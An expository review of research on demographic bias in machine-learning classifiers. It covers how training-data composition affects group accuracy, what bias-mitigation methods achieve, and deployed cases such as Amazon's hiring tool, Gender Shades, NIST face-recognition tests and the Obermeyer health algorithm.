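Three common explanations failed to predict these differences. Adding examples did not reliably help groups that were rare in the original training data, groups on which the original model performed badly, or groups with few positive or few negative cases. For example, patients with medical devices such as tubes made up less than 20% of the original training data, but the model's performance on them did not improve as their share rose.

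Alloula and colleagues instead propose the latent separation hypothesis. A network converts each image into a list of numbers, its latent representation, and the last layer bases its decision on those numbers. If sick men and sick women have similar representations, and healthy men and healthy women do too, the last layer can learn from one sex how to classify the other. If the representations differ between the sexes, it needs examples of both.

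They measure the separation with the total variation distance. This is the largest difference, over all possible sets of representations, between the probabilities that members of the two groups fall in the set. It is 0 if the groups' representations have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. Alloula and colleagues calculate it separately for positive and negative cases. If neither distance exceeds ε, and two classifiers use the same representations but have last layers trained on different mixes of groups, their theorem states that

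|Acc₁(a) − Acc₂(a)| ≤ 2ε + |Acc₁ − Acc₂|

where Acc(a) is a classifier's accuracy in group a and Acc is its overall accuracy. If ε is 0.02 and the overall accuracies differ by one percentage point, changing the mix can alter a group's accuracy by at most five points.

The theorem holds only if the groups also have the same share of positive cases. Suppose two equally large groups have 90% and 10% positive cases, and the representations contain no information about the label, so ε is 0. A last layer trained on the first group labels everyone positive, and one trained on the second labels everyone negative. Both classify half of all people correctly, so the bound is zero, but their accuracies in the first group are 90% and 10%. The bound does hold for balanced accuracy, which Alloula and colleagues report in their experiments. The theorem shows that little separation means little sensitivity,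 but it doesn't show that a large separation must cause trouble.

The experiments also provide evidence that the more separated two groups are, the more a classifier's accuracy on each depends on its share of the training data. In one experiment, the task was to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. Colouring the digits red or green separated them little, and leaving one colour out of the fine-tuning data had almost no effect. Digits above and below five were about twice as far apart as the two colours, and accuracy on either set dropped sharply when its share of the data fell. Greater separation also went with greater sensitivity in the three realistic datasets. The correlation persisted when the researchers retrained whole networks, and the effects were then up to ten times as large.

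Alloula and colleagues also added a penalty for separating the groups during a network's original training. This reduced the separation by about 13%, and the slope of accuracy against allocation fell from 0.01 to 0.00. The result suggests a causal link, but the slope was tiny to begin with.

The hypothesis fits the other results too. Birds and planes need different visual features, so each group of pictures needed its own examples. Men's and women's incomes depend on much the same features, so a modest number of women was enough. The hypothesis also explains why strong proxies do not make a group's absence harmful by themselves. The chest X-rays reveal a patient's sex almost perfectly, but removing women widened the gap by only 0.05. A network trained to detect disease can ignore the signs of sex in an image as long as they don't help it predict the labels. Label bias can make those signs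 predictive, which is why proxies matter so much more when labels are biased.

A mathematical model suggests that the amount of data matters as well. In *Bias-inducing geometries*, Sarao Mannelli, Gerace and colleagues (2022) modelled two groups as overlapping clouds of data points, each with its own correct linear rule, and calculated what a single linear classifier would learn from both. They used a method from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, and checked the results against simulations. When the two rules differed and one group was rare, the classifier followed the larger group's rule. When the rules were similar, the small group did better with a shared classifier than with one trained only on its own data, unless the whole dataset was very small. But even with identical rules, the classifier could be much less accurate for the small group if group membership was correlated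 with the label and data was scarce.

Equal numbers of examples from each group didn't guarantee equal accuracy in this model, because a group whose members vary more needs more examples. Two experiments that remove the same share of a group can give different results because the group needs a different rule in only one of them, or because one dataset is large enough that the remaining examples suffice.

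### Whether pretraining fills the gaps

An organisation with little data can start from a foundation model, a large model that others have already trained on broad data. This pretraining might supply the variety that the organisation's own records lack. Alloula and colleagues tested this with two radiology models, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, each pretrained on more than a million images.

Both models separated patients by age and sex more than the researchers' own networks had, perhaps because a general-purpose model has to record many features of an image. But they separated images most by how staff had taken the X-ray, such as the angle of view. Alloula and colleagues therefore predicted that balancing the fine-tuning data by view or procedure would help more than balancing it by sex or ethnicity. Balancing the imaging attributes did raise average accuracy within the groups by two to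 three percentage points, while balancing by sex or ethnicity had little effect. A million images had thus largely made up for missing demographic groups, but not fully for missing types of image.

That conclusion depends on how the researchers defined the groups. Alloula and colleagues compared white patients with all other patients, and they caution that a smaller ethnic group within the second category might still need its own training examples.

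Jimenez-del-Toro, Ozbulak and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Demographic Composition and Supervision Budgets*, found a less stable pattern for age. They fine-tuned pretrained models on patients under 60, on patients aged 60 or over, or, for some models, on a mixture, with the same number of images in each case. One task was to recognise an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. They increased the number of positive examples from 100 to 500 and tested on patients of all ages. They measured average precision, which rises towards 1 as a model gets better at ranking sick patients above healthy ones.

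For EVA-X-B, a model pretrained on chest X-rays, the results were:

| Fine-tuning data | 100 positive examples | 500 positive examples |
|---|---|---|
| Under 60 only | 0.596 | 0.670 |
| 60 and over only | 0.643 | 0.655 |
| Mixed ages | 0.538 | 0.654 |

With 100 positive examples, training on the mixed data gave worse results than training on either age group alone, the opposite of what one would expect if more diverse data helped. With 500, neither age group alone was significantly better than the mixture. DINOv3-B, a general-purpose pretrained model, changed in the other direction on the same task, with data from older patients becoming relatively more useful as the number of positive examples grew. In a second task, detecting diabetic eye disease, data from older patients became relatively more useful for both models tested.

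These differences may be partly due to chance. The margins of error account for which patients were in the test set but not for variation between training runs, and D'Amour and colleagues had shown that retraining a model with a different random seed can change its behaviour considerably. Adding positive examples while keeping the number of negative ones fixed also made the disease more common in the training data.

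The choice of pretrained model affected scores more than the patients' ages did. Fine-tuned on younger patients, EVA-X-B scored 0.596 with 100 positive examples, while DINOv3-B never scored above 0.426, even with several times as many. The two models also differ in design, so their pretraining images may not explain the whole gap. But for a hospital with only a hundred positive cases, finding a model pretrained on the right kind of image could help more than adjusting the mix of patients.

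Measuring latent separation could show the hospital which gaps remain before it pays for more data. But the hospital would need enough patients from each group, because small samples make groups look further apart than they are. In the skin-lesion data, the smallest group had only 60 images, and Alloula and colleagues regard the estimates there as less reliable.

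## What bias mitigation achieves when the data cannot be improved

An organisation that cannot collect more records can still change how it trains a classifier on the ones it has, or how it uses the trained classifier's scores. These changes have worked best where the records misrepresent a group in a known way, or where many rules fit the data equally well and some treat the group better. They have achieved much less where a group has too few records, because nearly every method has to estimate something about the group from those records.

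### What each method needs from a small group

Reweighting makes errors on some records count more during training. The computer minimises

(1/n) × Σ wᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where wᵢ is the weight of record i. Resampling does much the same by repeating some records or leaving others out. If 50 of 1,000 records come from a small group, a weight of 19 gives those 50 as much influence as the other 950. But anything the classifier learns about the group still rests on 50 people. If half the group is qualified, for example, an estimate of that share from 50 members has a standard error of seven percentage points, whatever the weight. A missing combination of traits stays missing, because there is no record to weight. Engineers need to know who belongs to the group during training, but not afterwards.

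Adversarial training, the technique that Blass called "bias mitigation", uses two networks. One is the classifier, and the other, the adversary, tries to work out each person's group from the classifier's output. Training adjusts the adversary to reduce its own loss, L_group, and adjusts the classifier to reduce

L_label − α × L_group

where L_label is the classifier's loss in predicting the outcome, and α sets how much the classifier gains by confusing the adversary. In a well-known version from 2018, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell also removed from each adjustment of the classifier any part that would help the adversary. An adversary that sees only the output pushes the classifier towards demographic parity, and one that also sees the true outcome pushes it towards equalized odds. With a small group, the adversary is the weak point. If 99% of the training data comes from one group, an adversary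 that always guesses that group is right 99% of the time. It may never learn to recognise the other 1%, and the classifier then has little reason to treat them differently.

Engineers can also change the goal of training from the lowest average error to the lowest error in the worst-off group:

min over f of [ max over a of P(f(x) ≠ y | A = a) ]

Some methods train a classifier to reduce the error of the worst-off group, so that a slightly lower average error no longer makes up for a high error rate in a small group. A typical method repeatedly measures each group's error and draws more training examples from the group with the highest. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) points out that these errors have to be measured on held-out examples, because a large network makes almost no errors on its training data. If a group has 20 held-out members and a true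 error rate of 10%, the measurement has a standard error of nearly seven percentage points, so training may concentrate on a group whose measured error was high only by chance.

Group-specific thresholds change the score at which a person gets an invitation, without changing the classifier. To equalise true positive rates, an employer lowers the threshold for the group whose qualified members it misses more often. Suppose it is willing to miss about 10% of a group's qualified members. With scores for 100 of them, it can set the threshold at the tenth-lowest score, and the chance that it will miss more than 20% in future is about 0.2%. With scores for only ten, it can set the threshold at the lowest, and that chance rises to 11%. A threshold cannot change how the classifier ranks people within a group, so it does little for a group whose qualified and unqualified members get similar scores.

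Such thresholds require the employer to use each applicant's group in the decision, which the law often forbids. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of an online lender, found that loans to Black borrowers were less profitable than loans to other racial groups, and loans to men were less profitable than loans to women. This suggests the lender misjudged those borrowers' risk. Adding race and gender to the risk model would correct the error but violate US fair lending law.

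### Recovering the best rule from distorted records

*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) makes the strongest theoretical case for mitigation. It proves that adding a fairness constraint to training can produce the best possible classifier from data that would otherwise produce a worse one.

In one example, an employer has 540 applicants from a large group and 180 from a small one. In both groups, the best possible rule accepts half the applicants and is wrong about a third of them, because the recorded features do not fully determine who is qualified. Two thirds of the small group's qualified applicants are then lost from the records, regardless of their features.

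| | Large group | Small group, all applicants | Small group, surviving records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule accepts | 180 qualified, 90 unqualified | 60 qualified, 30 unqualified | 20 qualified, 30 unqualified |
| Best rule rejects | 90 qualified, 180 unqualified | 30 qualified, 60 unqualified | 10 qualified, 60 unqualified |

On the surviving records, rejecting everyone in the small group makes 30 errors, while the best rule makes 40, so ordinary training will produce a classifier that rejects the whole group. Among the 180 people who actually applied, rejecting the whole group makes 90 errors, while the best rule makes 60.

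Equal opportunity, which requires the same true positive rate in both groups, keeps training from choosing a classifier that rejects the whole small group. On the records, the best rule accepts 180 of 270 qualified people in the large group and 20 of 30 in the small one, so its true positive rate is two thirds in both. A classifier that rejects the whole small group has a true positive rate of zero there, so to satisfy the constraint it would have to reject every qualified person in the large group as well. Rejecting everybody makes 300 errors on the records, compared with 220 for the best rule. Blum and Stangl's theorem shows that the best rule also makes fewer errors than the rules in between.

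Let r be the small group's share of applicants, η the share of people about whom the best rule is wrong, and β the chance that a qualified member's record survives. The method works when

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)β − η) > 0

In the example, the left side is 0.22. If η is below 1/3 and r is below 1/2, the condition holds no matter how many qualified people are missing, as long as some remain. A similar result holds when someone has wrongly marked the group's qualified members as unqualified.

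Demographic parity excludes the best rule in the example, because that rule accepts 50% of the large group but only 42% of the small group's surviving records (50 of 120). Equalized odds works when records are missing, as in the example, but not when labels are wrong. If the employer had kept the 60 lost applicants but wrongly marked them unqualified, the best rule's false positive rate would appear to be 47% in the small group, against 33% in the large group.

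Reweighting works in the example too. Counting each surviving qualified member three times restores the original proportions, and the employer can calculate that weight by comparing the two groups. But the comparison can mislead when the data are distorted in more than one way. Suppose a group has 80 people, 20 of them qualified. Two thirds of the unqualified people are missing from the records, and a clerk marks half of the qualified people as unqualified. Of the 40 remaining records, ten are marked qualified. That is still a quarter, so there appears to be no need to reweight, even though half of the qualified people have the wrong label. Blum and Stangl proved that equal opportunity recovers the best rule even with both distortions.

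The theorem relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that the supply of records is unlimited and that developers know or can infer each person's group. It also assumes that both groups have the same share of qualified people, that the best rule is equally accurate in both, and that qualified people go missing regardless of their features. If all the missing records belonged to female engineers, neither the remaining records nor the constraint would show how to treat female engineers. The theorem therefore counters the claim that mitigation cannot correct distorted data, but it does not address Blass's point about combinations that the data lacks. In a real dataset the size of the example, the constraint would also depend on just 30 qualified people, whose measured true positive rate has a standard error of about nine percentage points.

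### Choosing among equally accurate models

The language models that D'Amour and colleagues retrained were about equally accurate but differed in how strongly they associated jobs with one sex. In *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) call the existence of many equally accurate models "model multiplicity" and see it as an opportunity to reduce discrimination. They argue that when a classifier selects one group less often than another, there is almost always an equally accurate classifier with a smaller gap, which they call a less discriminatory algorithm.

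Suppose 50 men and 50 women apply for a job, and half of each group are qualified. One classifier rejects ten qualified women and accepts ten unqualified men, so it selects 70% of the men and 30% of the women. Another rejects five qualified men and five qualified women, and accepts five unqualified applicants of each sex, so it selects 50% of both groups. Both classify 80 of the 100 applicants correctly, so a company that compared them only on accuracy would have no reason to choose the fairer one.

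Developers routinely train many candidate models to find the most accurate one, so comparing the models' selection gaps adds little work. Black and colleagues therefore want the law to require companies that use classifiers for employment, housing or credit to make a reasonable search for a model with a smaller gap. They also say a search may achieve little, because a classifier with few errors has few to redistribute, nobody knows in advance which change will narrow the gap most, and a thorough search may cost more than the company can afford.

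Their main practical example is Upstart, an online lender that let an independent monitor examine its model. The monitor found significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants than for white ones, then tried different subsets of the model's input features and different training settings. Several of the resulting models had a smaller gap and performed within the margin of uncertainty of Upstart's own measure. Upstart declined to adopt the monitor's approach, saying it would make its models unacceptably less accurate. The case is good evidence that a limited search can find alternatives, but whether they count as "equally accurate" depends heavily on how that term is defined, and the two sides never agreed on a definition.

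*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) examines when accuracy makes a gap in selection rates unavoidable. Take two groups of 100 people, with 50 qualified in one and 25 in the other, and score a classifier by its true positive rate minus its false positive rate. A perfect classifier scores 1. The way to select equal numbers from both groups that lowers the score least is to accept 25 of the 125 unqualified people, which brings it to 0.8. So for any classifier that scores 0.8 or less, some set of decisions has no gap and scores at least as well. This calculation assumes that somebody knows who is truly qualified, so it does not show that a company could find those decisions from its applicants' records. Finding the least discriminatory classifier can also take an impractical amount of computing, but a company with that knowledge could efficiently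 find one that comes close.

They then tested a simple search on real data. They retrained a model on 100 random resamples of the training data, chose the model with the smallest selection gap on one set of held-out people, and evaluated it on another set. The table compares the chosen model with the average of all 100. A dagger marks a statistically significant change, and utility is a score like the one above.

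| Dataset and model | Change in gap (percentage points) | Change in utility | How often the search chose the candidate with the smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, decision tree | −4.5† | −0.011 | 73% |
| Adult, logistic regression | −1.7† | −0.019† | 64% |
| Adult, random forest | −1.0† | +0.012† | 37% |
| German Credit, decision tree | −0.2 | −0.001 | 1% |
| German Credit, logistic regression | −1.4 | −0.006 | 2% |
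| German Credit, random forest | −0.6 | +0.003 | 1% |

On Adult, the search narrowed the gap for every model. On the much smaller German Credit dataset, it found the fairest candidate about as often as a random choice among 100 would. Laufer and colleagues attribute the lack of significant results there to the small sample and to a gap that was already tiny. A company with few records may therefore have a less discriminatory model among its candidates but be unable to identify it.

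A more flexible search makes this worse. Without a limit on complexity, some rule always has perfect accuracy on one dataset and no gap on another, such as a rule that accepts exactly the people marked qualified in the old records and everybody in the new ones. Laufer and colleagues conclude that courts should ask how an alternative is likely to perform on new people, which takes judgement as well as measurement. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that regulators who test whether an alternative exists also have only finite data.

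Estimates of how much fairer a model could be depend on which models are considered. In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) found that the fairest of the roughly equally accurate models was much fairer than one picked at random. But they counted every possible set of decisions about the people in a dataset as a model, including some that no training method would produce. Their result is therefore better evidence that deliberately searching for a fairer model is worthwhile than of how much fairness a real search would gain.

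Companies have objected that the search for a less discriminatory model might never end. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes stopping when the expected benefit of one more model is less than the cost of training it, and gives a method for estimating that benefit as the search proceeds. In the paper's tests on credit and housing data, each new model after about the sixtieth improved the result by only hundredths of a percentage point. In several cases, fewer than ten models were enough. The method covers only repetitions of one training procedure, so a company that reaches the stopping point could still gain from different features or more data.

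Lenders have the most practice at mitigating bias. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 people in and around the US financial industry. They found that regulated lenders all had teams responsible for preventing discrimination, but that lenders varied widely in how they searched for less discriminatory alternatives.

### Learning several rules at once

Retraining with new random seeds may produce many versions of the same easy rule. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduces DivDis, a method that makes a network learn rules that rely on different features. Suppose all the cows in the labelled photographs stand on grass and all the camels on sand. The network has two outputs, and both must label these photographs correctly. Training also penalises statistical dependence between the outputs on a separate set of unlabelled photographs,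 which includes cows on sand. One output then tends to rely on the animal and the other on the background. Simply rewarding disagreement would not achieve this, because two outputs that always gave opposite answers would be using the same feature.

Engineers then label a few of the photographs on which the outputs disagree most, and keep the output that gets more of them right. In one test, all the waterbirds in the labelled data appeared against water and all the landbirds against land. DivDis correctly classified 82% of the photographs in the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy, compared with 35% for a pair of networks trained separately. With four extra labels, it did better than two other methods that used 128.

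In another test, Lee and colleagues varied how often the missing combinations appeared in the labelled data. Each image joined a handwritten digit to a picture of a car or a truck, and the task was to recognise the vehicle. When the digit always matched the vehicle, ordinary training and a method that minimises the worst-off group's error both did no better than guessing, while DivDis was right more than 75% of the time. Its advantage disappeared as they added more mismatched images to the labelled data.

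DivDis can also do worse than simpler methods when the labelled data contains some examples of every combination. On photographs of celebrities, it correctly classified 55% of the worst-served group. A competing method reached 81% when engineers used group labels to tune it, but only 41% when they tuned it for average accuracy.

An employer whose records contain only male engineers and female nurses could use this approach if its current applicants include female engineers. It would only need to assess how well a few of them would do the job. The method still needs examples of such cases, but most can be unlabelled, and unlabelled examples are usually much cheaper to collect. If no female engineers apply, the two rules give the same result for every applicant, and the employer has no way to choose between them.

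### Fairness that makes every group worse off

Mitigation can narrow the gap between groups while harming the group it should help. Levelling down usually hurts only the better-served group, but Zietlow and colleagues found that common mitigation methods for image classifiers made both groups worse off. The gap narrowed because the better-served group lost more.

They tested the methods on the same celebrity photographs, with sex as the protected attribute, and averaged the results over the 13 traits the networks had to recognise. Oversampling, adversarial training, penalties for unfairness and several other methods all lowered accuracy for the worse-served sex, compared with networks trained without any constraint. All but one of the fairness methods also lowered true positive rates. Only the researchers' own approach, which added synthetic images, raised accuracy for the worse-served sex.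 In one comparison it raised that accuracy from 85.7% to 85.9% but widened the gap in true positive rates from 23 to 25 percentage points, so an engineer judging by the gap alone would have rejected it.

The explanation uses the same split into noise, bias and variance as Chen, Johansson and Sontag's. A large network fits its training images almost perfectly, so bias is close to zero, and noise is too if each image has a single label that everyone treats as correct. The gap on new images is then roughly

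|V(A) − V(B)|

the difference in variance between the groups. A constraint on training errors has nothing to correct, because there are hardly any. Equal opportunity also holds for a classifier that decides at random, so anything that makes a network less accurate can move it towards fairness by that measure. Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging a classifier by the error rate of its worst-off group, and collecting more data on that group.

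Their argument is weaker for simple models trained on tables of personal data. Such models make many errors on their training data, and balancing those errors across groups can also balance the errors they make on new people. The argument also covers only fairness measures that a perfect classifier would satisfy, which excludes demographic parity when the groups have different qualification rates.

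### Removing information about the group

Fair representation learning tries to remove all information about a person's group from the features a network extracts, often by adversarial training. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) proved that the method cannot be both effective and harmless when the test data comes from the same population as the training data.

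They divide the features of an image into those that the disease causes, X_Z, and those that reveal the patient's group, X_A. A dataset is unbiased in their sense if, once X_Z is known, X_A does not help to predict the label Y:

P(Y | X_Z) = P(Y | X_Z, X_A)

Removing group information from a classifier is effective only if ordinary training would have used that information. Training uses it only when it helps to predict the labels, so the training data must be biased. The removal is harmless only if it loses nothing useful for the test data, so the test data must be unbiased. Both conditions cannot hold when the training and test data come from the same population, so in that case removing group information is either unnecessary or harmful to accuracy.

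The proof assumes that ordinary training ignores irrelevant features, which is realistic only with plenty of data. With few records, a network may learn an accidental link between group and label, and removing group information might then help. Jones and colleagues found no sign of this when they trained 660 networks on chest X-rays, skin images and eye scans, covering eleven combinations of dataset and protected attribute. When the training and test data matched, removing group information left accuracy about the same or lowered it.

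They also added bias to one group's training data and tested the networks on unaltered data. When they corrupted the group's images, removing group information improved accuracy for that group, provided group membership was easy to detect from the images. It helped little when they dropped cases to change how common the disease was in the group, or when they corrupted the labels. Where group membership was hard to detect from the images, removing this information made accuracy substantially worse for both groups, perhaps because the features that indicated group membership also carried information about the disease.

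These results conflict less with Blum and Stangl's theorem than they may seem to. Removing group information pushes a classifier towards demographic parity, and Blum and Stangl proved that demographic parity fails to recover the best rule when records are missing or mislabelled. Equal opportunity can recover it under their assumptions. One method's failure to repair a defect in the data is therefore weak evidence that no other method could.

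### When mitigation helped and when it did not

Mitigation corrected distorted records when somebody knew what was wrong with them. Jones and Glocker argue that this knowledge has to come from outside the data, because conflicting explanations can fit any training set equally well. In the employer's surviving records, 50% of the large group is qualified but only 25% of the small one, and two explanations fit. If two thirds of the small group's qualified applicants are missing, equal opportunity leads to the best rule. If the records are complete and the difference is real, rejecting the whole small group makes the fewest errors, and requiring equal opportunity adds ten errors. Blum and Stangl mention evidence that could settle such a question, for example that two groups commit certain crimes at similar rates but police arrest one group for them far more often.

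When a classifier could have learned any of several rules, mitigation helped if the organisation could measure how the rules differed. The search for less discriminatory models succeeded on a large dataset but failed on a small one. DivDis needed only a few labels, but the unlabelled data had to contain the combinations missing from the labelled data. None of the methods could help with a combination missing from both.

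Mitigation helped least when large networks made errors on a group because they had too few varied examples of it. Most of the constraints and penalties that researchers tried on such networks narrowed the gap between groups without improving results for the group itself. A company can check for this by comparing each group's error rate before and after mitigation, using people whose data was not used in training. If a group has only a few dozen records, setting some aside for this test leaves fewer for training.

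## Discrimination found in deployed systems and how far data explains it

Companies usually keep their training data secret, so the cause of discrimination in their classifiers is harder to establish than in experiments where researchers remove a group from the training set and know exactly what they changed. People often blame poor coverage in the training data, which is plausible in several famous cases but wrong in one of the most important.

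### A hiring tool trained mostly on men's résumés

Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported for Reuters that Amazon had been building programs since 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. His sources were five unnamed people familiar with the project. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the ratings of applicants for software developer and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The programs had learned from ten years of CVs, most of them from men, according to Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018). Goodman, in *Why Amazon’s Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, adds that the tool marked down graduates of certain women's colleges and any CV containing the word "women's".

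A shortage of women in the training data does not by itself make a classifier penalise the word "women's". Suppose an employer hires 10% of applicants whatever their sex. If only ten résumés contain the word, there is a 35% chance that the employer hired none of those ten applicants, and a classifier could then learn to penalise it. With a hundred such résumés, the chance that none were hired falls to about 1 in 38,000. Ten years of applications to Amazon probably included far more than ten résumés with the word. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for a penalty on "women's", though it could explain a penalty on the name of a small college.

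Two other explanations fit better. Amazon's recruiters may have favoured men in the past, which would have biased the labels. Or the programs may have scored résumés by how closely they resembled those of existing engineers, as Goodman's account suggests. Anything rare among those engineers would then count against an applicant, even if Amazon had always hired fairly. Reuters did not report what outcome the programs learned to predict, so outsiders cannot tell which is right.

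Amazon's engineers made the programs ignore the offending terms, but they couldn't be sure they had found every proxy. The programs also favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which appear more often on male engineers' résumés. Arab News' *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018) reports that Amazon shut the project down when the results were almost random, so removing the bias against women would not have made the tool useful. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, so the case shows that a classifier can learn bias, but not that women lost jobs because of it.

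### Google's missing gorillas

In 2015 Google Photos, which sorts users' pictures by what they show, labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas. Google removed the label as a temporary fix. Yonatan Zunger, then a senior engineer at Google, said the company was working on longer-term fixes, including "better recognition of dark-skinned faces", according to Business 2 Community.

The temporary fix was still in place eight years later. The app could not find gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys when The New York Times tested it in 2023, even in photographs that showed them. PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023) reports that Apple's photo app had the same gap and returned results for "gorilla" only when the word appeared in the picture, for example on a roll of Gorilla Tape.

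Blocking a label is a crude form of post-processing. It guarantees that nobody receives the insulting label, but it may not make the classifier any better at recognising Black people. Zunger's remark suggests that Google thought its program was weaker on dark skin, as one would expect if the training data contained few dark-skinned people. Photographs that underexpose dark skin could have the same effect.

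Google might not have restored the label even with better training data, because the mistake is so offensive that making it once in a million photographs of Black people may be too often. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in a million, an engineer would have to check about three million such photographs and find no mistakes.

### Face analysis before and after a public audit

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. They built a test set of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, so that it included many women and men with both darker and lighter skin. A year later, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the same photographs for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The error rates were:

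| Company | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Darker-skinned men, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 6.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 12.0% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 0.7% | 34.5% | 4.1% |

Face++ was as accurate on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned men, but it misclassified about a third of darker-skinned women, so dark skin alone did not cause the errors. The cause could be a training set with many darker-skinned men but few darker-skinned women, or the program could have learned to treat short hair as a sign of a man.

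Buolamwini and Gebru also found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one standard collection of faces and 86.2% of another. These collections are public benchmarks, not the three companies' training data, so the figures don't show what caused the errors, although people often quote them as the cause. They are better evidence of why the companies could have missed the problem, because an average over such a benchmark gives little weight to darker-skinned women.

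The second test came closer to showing a cause, because the companies had changed their programs since the first. Microsoft said it had collected more varied training data, but it had also improved the classifier, so nobody outside the company can say how much the data contributed. The companies also knew how they would be tested. Still, the errors fell too quickly to have been an unavoidable limit of the technology. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, still had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% on darker-skinned women in 2018, so public criticism may have mattered as much as any technical obstacle.

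More recent tests of a related task, estimating age from a photograph, also show gaps between groups shrinking in the newest programs, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

### False matches in face recognition

Face recognition programs judge whether two photographs show the same person. A false negative is a missed match, and a false positive is a match between two different people. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests programs that developers submit. Its *FRTE Demographics* explains that false negatives depend heavily on the quality of the photographs, but false positives differ between demographic groups even when the photographs are good.

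In 2019 NIST found that the false positive rates of face recognition programs often varied between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates often varied by factors below 3. Some newer programs still have large gaps. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes searches of a database of about 350,000 people born in four regions. For each program, the testers set the threshold so that 0.2% of searches for East European women who were not in the database returned a false match. One program's rate was no more than three times that in any group, but another's was about 200 times as high for East Asian women, or roughly 40% of searches.

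Part of that difference comes from the database. It contains 94,115 East Asian women but only 27,994 East European women, so an East Asian woman is more likely to resemble somebody in it. If the risk grows in proportion to the number of people, the gap per comparison falls to about 60-fold. The database contains only 10,675 West African women, so for them the same adjustment widens the gap, from 19-fold in one program's searches to about 50-fold per comparison.

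False match rates also vary with age. In the June 2026 talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) presented NIST's results for a face recognition program from March 2023. The program wrongly matched about 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65, compared with 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35.

The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* objects that such ratios can make tiny error rates look alarming. In one of the 2019 examples, the false match rate was ten times higher for Black women than for white men, but it was still only 0.1%. That is a fair point about unlocking a phone, which takes one comparison. A search of a database takes many. If m is the false match rate for one comparison and N is the number of people in the database, the chance of at least one false match is

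1 − (1 − m)^N

With 1,000 people from the same group in the database, a false match rate of 0.1% per comparison gives a 63% chance of at least one false match per search, and a rate of 0.01% gives a 10% chance. The operator can reduce both by raising the threshold, but the program will then miss more true matches. Some programs search in ways that this formula does not describe.

NIST attributes the gaps in false positive rates to developers not training on diverse data and not mitigating bias by training their programs to equalise the rates. But Grother describes the tests as "black box", which means that NIST observes what a program does without examining how its developer built it. The explanation is therefore an expert judgement rather than a test result.

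The best support for the training-data explanation comes from comparing developers. In the 2019 tests, American programs had more false positives on Asian faces than on white ones, while programs developed in Asia showed no dramatic difference, according to Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics*. Grother notes that some Chinese programs have low false match rates on Chinese faces. Developers in Asia probably train on more Asian faces, which would make this a natural experiment on training data coverage. But they probably also test and adjust their programs on Asian faces, which could have much the same effect.

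Errors in daily use also have causes other than training data. The Federal Trade Commission found that a face recognition system at Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, had produced thousands of false matches. For live surveillance of this kind, Grother lists low-resolution images as a technical cause of false positives, alongside demographic differences. A more varied training set would not improve the images from a shop's poor cameras.

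### A health algorithm with the wrong label

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, 2019) had far better evidence about the cause of discrimination. They studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. They had its inputs, its scores, the outcome it predicted, and the later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital.

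The hospital automatically selected patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the extra care. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. The researchers simulated closing this gap by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which no algorithm could know in advance, so a better algorithm might not achieve the same change.

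The algorithm did not use race. It predicted patients' medical costs for the following year about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, costs in that year were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. An auditor who checked the predictions only against costs would have found little wrong.

Costs reflected illness differently in Black and White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including barriers that poor patients face in getting care, discrimination by doctors and a lack of trust in the health system. Even a perfect prediction of costs would therefore rank Black patients below equally sick White patients on average. Training on more records of the same kind, from either group, would only have brought the algorithm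 closer to that ranking.

The researchers confirmed that the label mattered by training new models on the same patients and features, changing only what the models predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The model trained on chronic conditions was worse at predicting spending. Its highest-risk patients accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the model trained on cost. How much that matters depends on whether the programme exists to save money or to treat the sickest people.

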